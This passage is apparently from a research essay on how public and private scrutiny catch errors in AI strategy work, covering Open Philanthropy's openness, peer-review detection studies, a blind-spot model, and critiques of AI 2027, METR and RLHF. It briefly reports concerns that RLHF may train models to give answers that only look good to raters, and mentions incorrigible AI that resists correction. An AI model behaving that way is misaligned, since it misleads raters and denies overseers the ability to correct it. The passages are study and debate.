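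This recollection deserves weight because Karnofsky had expected the opposite and had put great effort into making openness work. But it is one person's memory rather than a count, and its wording is narrow, since someone who leaves two excellent comments and is then invited to talk to the staff is no longer an unexpected source. Readers raised this problem at once. One suggested that public writing attracts people who become informed, get to know the staff and then give their criticism privately. Another added that if such people stop counting as members of the public, public discourse will look useless almost by definition.

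Karnofsky accepted that this had happened in some cases, but replied that attracting future critics requires publishing only enough to interest them, which is far less than explaining every decision. That is a fair answer about recruitment, but the new critics will still need the full reasoning at some point, and if it isn't public, the funder decides who gets it.

Karnofsky offered several other explanations. The outside critics may have been right and the staff may have failed to learn from them. People who have thought about a subject for years may also find it hard to learn from anyone with different assumptions, as often happens in academia. He thought ignoring outsiders was justified in some cases but not others. He also admitted that he might have valued openness as an outsider who needed information, and valued it less once he could get information by asking. He believed this was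 part of the reason, though less important than the costs and benefits he had described. One commenter distrusted such explanations, because people commonly become less open to sharp changes of course as they gain influence, and give various reasons for it. Karnofsky agreed that his reasons were only his best guess.

Karnofsky also wrote in the 2016 update that the funder received few helpful reactions from a general audience because it couldn't make its full case to that audience. For example, an internal memo might dismiss the worry that a grant will help an AI company hire, on the grounds that the company already has plenty of good applicants. If staff publish only that they expect little effect on hiring, a sceptical reader can only repeat the worry, which staff will have heard before. A reader who saw the claim about applicants might know that the company had been unable to fill its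 most important posts.

Publishing only an outline of the reasoning does not fully explain why useful surprises were rare. Karnofsky found them especially rare in recent years, which fits the decline in published reasoning, but he did not recall many from the earlier period either, when GiveWell tried to publish nearly everything.

The way he read criticism may explain some of the remainder. He looked first at the summary of a long critique, did not feel obliged to read pieces longer than five pages, and generally responded when someone whose relationship he valued asked him to. A busy executive needs rules like these, but they are most likely to exclude a stranger with a complicated objection. The low yield therefore partly reflects how much outside criticism he read.

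Naik thought vague writing was to blame. Four posts he considered vague had averaged 4 comments each, while four he considered specific had averaged about 16. He picked the posts himself, and another reader replied that flawed or controversial posts attract comments while solid ones often get none. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how useful the comments were. Karnofsky denied that he wrote vaguely to avoid criticism. He said the broad posts summarised views that rested on many premises and were meant to help readers find where they disagreed.

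### Two tests with informed outsiders

GiveWell published its cost-effectiveness model for deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms, so outsiders could check it. In *Deworming and decay* (2022), the Happier Lives Institute tried to replicate the model and found a discrepancy between it and the data. GiveWell had assumed that the economic benefits stayed constant over time, while the institute argued that they should shrink. The institute also had to reconstruct GiveWell's reasons for the assumption, which GiveWell had not fully explained in public.

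GiveWell awarded the critics $20,000. It expected the correction to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and thought this would have influenced between $2 million and $8 million. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023), Alex Cohen credited the institute's criticism for the change. Miranda Kaplan, who worked on GiveWell's communications, put the eventual adjustment at around 10% and said the overall conclusion about deworming hadn't changed much.

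Publication clearly helped here, because critics had to see the model to replicate it. But these critics were professional researchers who also discussed the question with GiveWell, much like the informed critics Karnofsky valued. Deworming studies also contain earnings data that can contradict a model, while critics usually have no comparable data for testing an argument about whether a grant will start a race.

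A 2023 contest was less encouraging. Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays challenging its views on when transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Six winners shared $225,000, and a separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks. When a reader asked how the funder's views had changed, Schukraft answered that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton".

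This supports Karnofsky better than his own recollection does. The contestants had a financial incentive, the judges had agreed to read them, and the funder's researchers had already published long reports on AI timelines, so entrants had more than an outline to criticise. Even so, the result doesn't show whether the judges were right to keep their views or merely hard to persuade. The contest also covered dates and probabilities rather than whether particular grants were doing harm, a question on which entrants would have had much less material.

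The evidence supports a modest version of Karnofsky's claim, that people who read a summary of an expert's reasoning seldom tell the expert something new and important. It doesn't show that outsiders would add little if they could read the full case for and against an AI strategy grant, because the funder has rarely given them one. Openness could also be worthwhile even if useful comments are rare, since one comment that stopped a large harmful programme could make up for many that changed nothing.

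### Other readers and future critics

Karnofsky's 2017 assessment dealt mainly with what public discourse did for Open Philanthropy. Readers of *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* replied that it also benefits everyone else. One said the funder's published research had saved them months of work and that they would often have reached worse conclusions on their own. Another argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, publishing benefits it less and its readers more. If so, a funder that considers only its own benefit will publish less as its work becomes more useful to others.

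A third reader described a foundation that shared its grant write-ups with a select group of like-minded foundations but declined to let the reader post them. Sharing write-ups this way takes little effort and avoids public criticism, but it excludes competent people who don't know whom to ask. Karnofsky replied that he still strongly preferred to publish useful material when he saw no significant downside, and that the most useful material overlapped little with the riskiest. A small overlap is plausible for background research, such as the funder's reports on biological risks. The overlap is probably larger for the reasons behind a disputed grant, because the doubts that make those reasons risky to publish are also what another funder considering the same grantee would want to know.

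Karnofsky relied on informed, engaged critics, and he was also concerned about how the next generation of them would develop "if all substantive conversations are happening offline". People learn to criticise a funder by reading its detailed reasoning, disagreeing with it and finding out whether they were right. If only trusted contacts can read that reasoning, a newcomer has to win the staff's trust first, which is probably easier for people who already share the staff's assumptions.

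The damage would also appear slowly. People who learned from the detailed write-ups of the early 2010s could keep giving good private advice for many years after the funder stopped producing them. During that time the funder would get the criticism it needed from people it already knew, and could reasonably conclude that it had lost very little by publishing less.

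## How the number and variety of readers affect the errors found

When a funder's staff show an analysis to ten colleagues and hear no serious objection, they will probably trust it more. How much more they should trust it depends on how often a careful reader notices a given mistake and whether all ten would overlook the same one. Medical journals have run experiments on what individual reviewers notice, but there is much less evidence about mistakes that a whole group overlooks. In a simple model, such mistakes limit how much a group can gain by adding readers who think alike.

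### How much one reader notices

Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found.

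Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught training package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the major errors. The number varied considerably between reviewers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review.

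The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly errors about the context of a study.

In an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues found that the two trained groups caught 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average soon after training, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

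Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) therefore tested readers on a published paper that already had many mistakes. That paper described a stem-cell treatment for heart failure and contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that couldn't both be true. In one table, a measurement fell from 1546 to 1539, but the change was given as −29.3. The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even those who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes on the task found 11.5%.

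The 260 readers found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed in their own long analysis, so a large and mostly inexperienced crowd can add something to expert scrutiny. But none noticed that the paper implied a patient had a negative score on a scale of heart-failure severity, which is impossible. If each reader had had a 4.7% chance of spotting that mistake, the probability of all 260 missing it would have been about four in a million. Some mistakes are much harder to spot than others, so an average detection rate overstates how reliably a crowd finds the hard ones.

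These percentages are only a rough guide to AI strategy work. The researchers knew what the errors were, whereas strategists can argue for years about whether something is a mistake. Medical reviewers also know what a sound trial looks like, but nobody has a comparable standard for judging whether a grant will speed up a race between AI companies. Readers of strategy work may therefore notice fewer errors. However, a funder's staff may read a colleague's memo more carefully than a reviewer reads a stranger's paper, and they can ask the author what a sentence means.

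Private readers also tend to work together. Journal reviewers usually write their reports separately, but people who comment on a shared document can see one another's remarks. A remark may lead someone to a better objection, or it may draw everyone's attention to the same paragraph.

### A model of detection

The following model is an illustration and not an estimate of how well any real organisation finds its mistakes. Suppose n readers each have a probability p of noticing a mistake, independently of one another. By the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse, the probability that at least one of them notices it is

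1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.25, the rate in the trial by Godlee and colleagues, ten readers would find the mistake 94% of the time.

Colleagues are rarely so independent. They may have a shared blind spot, which is a false assumption that they all hold and none of them questions. Let c be the probability that the insiders share a blind spot that hides this particular mistake. They can find it only when they don't, so their chance of finding it falls to

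(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

If none of the insiders can see the mistake in 60% of cases (c = 0.6), ten insiders find it 38% of the time. Doubling their number adds about two percentage points, and no number of insiders can find it more than 40% of the time.

Now add m outside readers who don't share the blind spot and who each notice the mistake with probability q. It escapes only if the insiders and the outsiders all miss it, so the chance of finding it becomes

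1 − {1 − (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]} × (1 − q)^m.

Adding twenty outsiders with q = 0.05, close to the average that Cole and colleagues measured, raises detection from 38% to 78%. Adding one outsider raises it to 41%, which is more than any number of extra insiders could achieve, even though an insider without the blind spot is five times as likely as an outsider to notice the mistake.

Outsiders still need some ability to find the mistake. If q is 0.005, twenty outsiders raise the chance of detection to only 44%, and reaching 78% would take about 205. Karnofsky's report that public comments rarely changed his organisation's views suggests that a q this low may be realistic for strangers who see only an outline of the reasoning.

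Nobody has measured c for AI strategy research, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Probability of a shared blind spot | 10 insiders | 20 insiders | 10 insiders, 20 outsiders at 5% | 10 insiders, 20 outsiders at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99.7% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 80% | 91% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 40% | 78% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% | 68% | 18% |

If insiders cannot share a blind spot, adding ten of them is worth slightly more than adding twenty fairly able outsiders. A group whose members think independently can therefore reasonably rely on them, especially if publishing would be burdensome or dangerous. As a shared blind spot becomes more likely, extra insiders add less and able outsiders add more.

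Training insiders is limited in the same way as adding more of them. At the *BMJ*, untrained reviewers found about 24% of the major errors, and the better of the trained groups found about 35%. If ten insiders improved by that much, the chance that at least one of them would find the mistake would rise only from 37% to 39% when c is 0.6.

The model also helps to compare publishing with selective disclosure. An average q of 0.005 could mean that one person in a hundred has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake and the rest have none. Showing the analysis to that one person would raise the chance of detection to 69%, far more than showing it to twenty people at random would. An author who knows what kind of knowledge the analysis lacks should therefore look for someone who has it. This is difficult with a shared blind spot, because an author who doesn't suspect that an assumption is false has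 no reason to look for an expert on it.

Some of the model's simplifications favor outsiders. The model leaves out the time that staff would spend on mistaken objections, which could be considerable if only one comment in a hundred were useful. It also assumes that outsiders don't share the insiders' blind spot, which is doubtful if both groups learned the subject from the same few essays. And finding a mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Critics had already complained to the journal about the stem-cell paper before Cole and colleagues ran their study, but the journal decided not to tell its readers about the discrepancies in the paper.

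### Why shared assumptions can hide sign errors

An arithmetic error is usually one person's mistake. If an analyst adds up a column of costs wrongly, a colleague has no particular reason to do the same, and anyone can check the numbers on the page. Readers may still miss the error, as the stem-cell paper shows, but each additional reader is another chance to catch it. The main exception is a faulty figure that everybody copies from the same spreadsheet.

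A sign error is more likely to come from something the analysis leaves out, such as a grant's effect on a race. If a foundation's staff all believe that rival companies will develop AI at the same speed whatever the foundation does, they may find this too obvious to write down. A reader could then check every sentence of their grant memo and find nothing wrong. A size error can also come from a shared assumption, such as an overly optimistic view of how productive researchers are, but staff can often detect it later by comparing results with forecasts. It is much harder to tell how fast the race would have been without the grant.

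A little evidence suggests that reviewers are worse at questioning background beliefs than at checking methods. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur rated the published reviews of 12 articles from July 2021 on a five-point scale. The median score was 4.5 for handling errors in the study itself, but only 2 for handling errors in what he calls the mental model, the underlying beliefs that the study relies on, such as whether the diagnostic categories make sense and how a treatment works. Arthur describes his own study as preliminary. He was its only author, and he rated how aware the reviewers seemed to be of such errors rather than counting known errors that they missed. The result fits the warning about context from the planted-error trial, but it doesn't show how large c is.

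Hiring may also make sign errors harder to find. Someone who thinks a foundation's grants do 4 units of good rather than 10 might still happily work there and argue for better grants, but someone who thinks they do 5 units of harm will probably not apply, or will leave. The foundation would then keep many of the people who could correct its size errors and lose those most likely to notice a sign error. This could happen even if managers welcomed criticism and never rejected anyone for their views. The argument is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. A foundation could partly offset it by paying sceptics to read its analyses.

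### An assumption in private governance documents

In 2019, Wei Dai noticed a possible shared blind spot when he read a small sample of private strategy documents. He had been asking publicly who was thinking about the global coordination that AI safety might require.

According to Dai, all the documents he had seen seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical safety could make human-level AI both safe and able to compete with systems built with fewer precautions. If so, the main task for governments and companies is to prevent a race to the bottom, in which some developers try to get ahead by spending too little on safety. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, in which case the world would at some point have to stop, limit or slow the development or use of advanced AI.

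The difference could determine whether a policy does good or harm. Suppose a governance researcher proposes helping the most careful company stay ahead of its rivals. If reasonable investment is enough to make AI safe, the policy might do 10 units of good by giving the leader time to take precautions. If it isn't enough, the policy might do 15 units of harm by helping that company build something it can't control. With these invented numbers, the policy is worth pursuing only if there is more than a 60% chance that reasonable investment is enough. A researcher who never questions that assumption won't do this calculation.

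Dai was well placed to notice the assumption because he followed the technical debate and could compare several governance documents. Someone asked to comment on a single draft would tend to focus on its argument, and a governance researcher might have found the premise too familiar to mention. But Dai was not fully an outside reader, because someone had chosen to give him access. His case therefore supports showing private work to people from another field more strongly than it supports publishing all of it.

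It is less clear that the authors had made a mistake. Dai asked whether his impression from such a limited sample was right. One person replied that it matched their own impression of governance researchers who weren't very involved in technical work, and named Bostrom as an exception. Another, whose views were about midway between Dai's and those of a typical governance researcher, gave a reason researchers might reasonably concentrate on less extreme measures. This person put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of the extreme cooperation Dai had in mind at about 5%, so they were glad for a substantial share of governance researchers to work on more likely scenarios and build credibility in the meantime.

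On this view, the assumption might have been a deliberate choice about which scenarios to study. But the same participant put the chance of getting an incorrigible AI, one that resists correction, at about 6%. That implies about a 60% chance that transformative AI would be incorrigible if it arrived within 20 years. An incorrigible AI isn't necessarily impossible to make safe at a reasonable cost, but the estimate suggests that the assumption would often be false in the scenarios where it mattered most. An author who deliberately adopts such a premise can help readers by stating it and explaining how the recommendations would change if it were false.

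The case also can't show how common shared blind spots are. The documents aren't public, and if a few people wrote them and commented on one another's drafts, their agreement may be little more than a single opinion. No one knows how many other people had similar access and noticed nothing unusual.

One suggestion for closing the gap was to convince technical researchers at OpenAI, FHI and similar organisations that safe, competitive AI wasn't possible, and ask them to tell their governance colleagues. Dai doubted it would be so simple. He knew of at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had come to think the goal was too difficult. Another person had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually contribute to safe, competitive AI, but as far as he knew, they had not written anything similar publicly. Dai thought most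 safety researchers didn't consider it their job to produce evidence that the goal was difficult, and that governance researchers would probably dismiss the few who spoke up as outliers.

A participant replied that their own impression was very different, but set the disagreement aside because settling it would have meant discussing specific people, which limited the usefulness of public debate on this point. Dai proposed a private forum where researchers could express such doubts frankly. That could expose a shared assumption if people were keeping quiet for fear of the consequences, but the forum would need members from both fields. Even so, the exchange happened only because Dai described the assumption in public. One respondent praised him for sharing the most useful part of the private information while revealing little of the rest.

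### The case for several kinds of research setting

In his comment on the essay by Rozendal and colleagues, Dai considered three ways for people outside the private discussions to contribute. They could try to join those discussions, press for them to become more public, or start a parallel public discussion. He guessed that a parallel discussion would be best if money and information hazards weren't a problem, because different ways of organising research produce different biases, and variety helps to avoid blind spots.

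Different groups of readers probably have different biases. Academics may favour questions that lead to publishable papers, and a company's staff may find it hard to conclude that the company shouldn't exist. Contributors to an online forum are freer from both pressures, but they may reward whatever is clever or popular and know little about how governments work. Someone who joins an existing discussion adds one more reader to it but may gradually adopt its assumptions, while a separate discussion is more likely to keep its own.

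The detection model gives this argument some support. Ten readers with p = 0.25 could be divided into two groups of five, each with its own 60% chance of a shared blind spot. If the blind spots are independent, at least one group finds the mistake 52% of the time, compared with 38% for a single group of ten. Five separate pairs would find it 62% of the time. Dividing the readers makes no difference if there are no blind spots, or if every group has the same one. Two institutes that recruit from the same courses and depend on the same funder may share blind spots, which would make them much less independent than they look.

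Dai's evidence was that Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that he had helped to develop, both came out of informal online forums rather than universities, companies or government institutes. These examples show that forums can produce original ideas, but not that they do so more often than other settings, since he didn't count the forums that produced nothing. Drexler's account of AI as a range of services came from a non-public process, according to another commenter. All three examples fit the view that no single kind of setting is best for every idea.

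The essay's co-author agreed with Dai and expected a wider range of feedback to improve the quality of ideas on average. Public discussion would also let people with few connections contribute, and outsiders could learn from it and contribute later. The co-author thought a few researchers with an engaged audience could sustain the field, and another participant guessed that ten active people would be enough for a lively discussion. A group that small could easily develop a shared blind spot, but that would matter less if the private groups did not have the same one.

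Separate groups also need some contact. The commenter who proposed semi-independent teams wanted them free to explore different questions but connected enough to coordinate and learn from one another. Without enough contact, teams would miss each other's discoveries, though too much could lead them all to share the same assumptions. In 2019, technical and governance researchers had different views about how hard it would be to make AI safe. As far as Dai could tell, this had done little to correct the private governance documents, because the two groups weren't comparing their assumptions.

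## What public scrutiny has caught in AI strategy work

Readers have found large mistakes in published forecasts of AI progress, and have argued in public that some well-meant grants and research did harm. Critics could often prove a number wrong from the code or the spreadsheet, but disputes about whether an action helped or harmed have gone on for years without either side proving its case.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

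In April 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They also released a model of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extended a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found in the length of tasks AI can complete, and allowed for AI speeding up AI research in the meantime.

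Eleven weeks later, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argued that the model had neither a good theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, wrote the critique in spare time and claimed no expertise in AI. The code was only about 300 lines long, and Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published.

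The critique exposed the most important bug by running the model backwards. The model contained a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, where 1 means no speed-up. For some past dates the multiplier fell below 1, as if AI tools had made researchers slower than having no AI at all. The fault lay in how the code filled in values between the present multiplier, about 1.1, and the 8.5 that Lifland expected once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway there, the code took the geometric mean of the two:

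√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The simulated research therefore sped up too early, and the superhuman coder arrived too soon. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues, estimates this bug's effect at about nine months. The team addressed all the bugs and weaknesses that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and made a few small improvements of its own. Together, these changes moved the median forecast with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team had advertised a bounty for criticism, and paid each of the two critics $500.

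Private circulation did not remove the errors of magnitude that public scrutiny later found in *AI 2027*. Drafts had circulated widely as Google documents before publication, and readers had argued over technical points in them, though it is unclear how many looked at the code. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had run the simulation recalls distrusting one of its assumptions and switching it off, but missing many of the other problems that titotal found.

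The suspicious assumption was that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time t and each later one takes a fraction d of the previous one, infinitely many doublings take

t + td + td² + … = t / (1 − d).

If the length of task that AI systems can complete first doubles in 5 months, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, that length becomes unlimited after 50 months. The starting length doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether systems start at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes. titotal thought this showed that something was wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues accepted the algebra but replied that anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable.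 Reading the code can't settle this disagreement. Lifland and colleagues now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than the 45% weight it had in the original model.

Fixing the bugs did not show that the later date was right, since it may still turn out to be too late. There is also little sign that the critique changed what anyone did. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028, but because of events since publication rather than the critique. Still, errors of this size could matter to people making plans. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A person who would not go if the chance of superhuman coders by 2027 were 55% might well go if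 it were 30%.

Mowshowitz also thought that the way to get criticism this careful is to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen. That worked for a famous scenario with a bounty, but a critic like titotal might never have examined an obscure report with the same bug.

### Cotra's draft report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on AI timelines to LessWrong in September 2020. She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated how soon someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Anyone could read and comment on the draft, but she asked people not to share it in ways that left out the detail, such as posting the main graphs on social media. She warned that it might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional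 view.

Ajeya Cotra released her 2020 draft report on AI timelines as a compromise between private circulation and full publication, and it drew substantial criticism. In March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, asked what researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power than they then had. He thought the answer justified much earlier dates than Cotra's. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attacked Cotra's method, arguing that brains and evolution use computation so differently from AI researchers that the comparison can't tell anyone when AI will arrive.

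Cotra published an update in August 2022, 23 months after the draft, and moved her median to about 2040. One of her reasons was that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and might be easier to build than the systems she had first pictured. The revision went in the direction Kokotajlo had argued for, but that doesn't show he caused it, because AI had also advanced quickly in the meantime. Nor was Cotra conceding Yudkowsky's point, since he rejected the whole approach and not just its result.

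Events have continued to reveal errors in Cotra's forecasts. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, the software engineering predictions she made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative the following month. No critic had to find the mistake, because the forecasts could soon be checked against events. Correcting a forecast for 2050 mostly depends on readers until events start to contradict it.

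Mistakes in parameters have moved other forecasts about as far. Lifland and colleagues mention a model of AI takeoff by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, in which some key parameters seem to have been so far off that correcting them moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo also challenged a public forecast by Ted Sanders, of OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4. Kokotajlo remembers their exchange in the comments as productive. Forecasters in this field can evidently publish estimates that are wrong by a decade, or by a factor of a billion, without finding them absurd.

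### METR's time horizons

Many of these forecasts rest on METR's measurements. Its researchers give AI systems software tasks and compare the results with how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first series dates from March 2025, and the analysis code and raw data are public.

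On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in that analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains what had gone wrong. METR assumes that a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Its code should have looked for the h and β that best fitted the results. Instead, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², a technique called regularization, and this made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, which could already do most of the tasks in the test, a flatter curve crossed the 50% line further out and produced a longer horizon. Removing the effect of the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

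METR's note on the correction does not name who found the mistake. A LessWrong commenter, tdko, reported that METR had found it, and gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12. If tdko is right, METR found its own mistake after about a year in which outsiders could have found it.

Many outsiders had been examining METR's estimates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis from around the same time, used a different statistical model and concluded that several growth curves fitted the data equally well, although their forecasts differed by years. It also claimed that METR overstated its 80% horizons, the lengths of task that AI models complete four times out of five, by roughly a factor of ten. METR staff replied that the critic had misunderstood what their method computed, and the critic withdrew that part of the explanation.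 A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician's comment initially stated the difference backwards, until another reader noticed. The exchange improved everyone's understanding of the estimates, but none of the participants claimed to have found the regularization mistake.

Other critics had focused on the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025, and suggests that the graph had influenced investors. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is a critique by someone who had written some of the tasks. One of METR's researchers replied that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*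 argues that many of the tasks, and some of the solutions, were already public, so they could have been in the models' training data.

Those critics had good reason to look at the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction and far more than the 20% from the mistake. When METR left out the tasks it counted as public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that the larger drop reflects the small number of tasks rather than training on the answers. The note also reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Two months earlier, in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors had complained that many readers overstated how precise the measurements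 were.

### A deworming estimate

An example from global health shows how much longer an error can last when the calculation is private. In 2006, a large reference work on disease control in poor countries put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year, roughly a year of healthy life. That made deworming look like one of the best bargains in global health. GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet after corresponding with the experts involved for several months. In September 2011 it reported five errors in the calculation. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, nearly a hundred times as much.

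A year earlier, GiveWell had learned that the book misprinted its range for a related disease, schistosomiasis, as $3.36 to $6.92 instead of $336 to $692. The correct figures appeared elsewhere in the same book, so a careful reader could have caught the misprint by comparing two pages. Nobody could have found the five spreadsheet errors from the published figure alone.

Even an error this large didn't reverse the conclusion that deworming was worthwhile. Two months later, GiveWell named a deworming charity one of its two top recommendations, largely because of separate evidence that treated children earn more as adults.

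### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. Open Philanthropy published an explanation saying it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because the partnership would give it a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. Readers could therefore judge both the reasoning and a conflict of interest.

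Within weeks, Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued on his blog that OpenAI made humanity less safe because competition with DeepMind would leave both laboratories less time for precautions. His argument implied that the grant was harmful, but Open Philanthropy had already made it when critics first read about it, so their objections couldn't inform the decision.

Fowler made a similar case years later but lacked the data to estimate how much the money mattered. OpenAI later released some of that data, stating in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk, that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was roughly a fifth of the donations, a large share for one funder. But it was small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, and Microsoft might have invested anyway.

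The value of the board seat is just as hard to judge. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A defender of the grant could say it helped put people on the board who were willing to act on their concerns, while a critic could argue that the influence Open Philanthropy had paid for failed when directors tried to use it. Both would have to guess how OpenAI would have developed without the grant, and how quickly other companies would have advanced without OpenAI.

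Critics saw early that the grant to OpenAI might do more harm than good. This serious concern looks more plausible now, since OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 clearly intensified competition. But the critics have not shown that the grant did more harm than good. That would take evidence about what the grant itself changed, such as whether OpenAI would have hired the same people or found the same money elsewhere.

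### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI risk, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. The method later helped turn language models into popular products, and some people in AI safety came to think it had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

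A result that OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 shows why safety benefits are hard to separate from commercial ones. People preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anyone concerned with safety could welcome a model that was better at doing what people asked, while an investor could see that a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 had become more useful.

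Paul Christiano, who had led much of this work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He regarded human feedback as a simple first step that researchers had to take before trying more ambitious safety methods. He also thought it had sped up AI only modestly, because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. Holding the method back might even have backfired, he argued, because companies would have kept building larger models and someone would have discovered later how to get much more out of them, leaving society less time to adjust.

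Critics replied that ChatGPT had brought a rush of investment and alarmed competitors, and that starting the race earlier mattered even if it would have begun eventually. They also doubted that the method would work on systems whose answers people can't judge. It may teach a model to produce answers that look good to the person rating them, which would make a dangerous model harder to recognise.

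The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about how long other ways of making models useful would have taken, and how much safety researchers learned that they couldn't have learned otherwise. Company staff who saw the decisions being made may know more, but much of what they know is private. The public argument made the possible harm much clearer but didn't establish whether the work was good or bad overall. By then, companies were already using human feedback routinely.

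### Contests that paid for criticism

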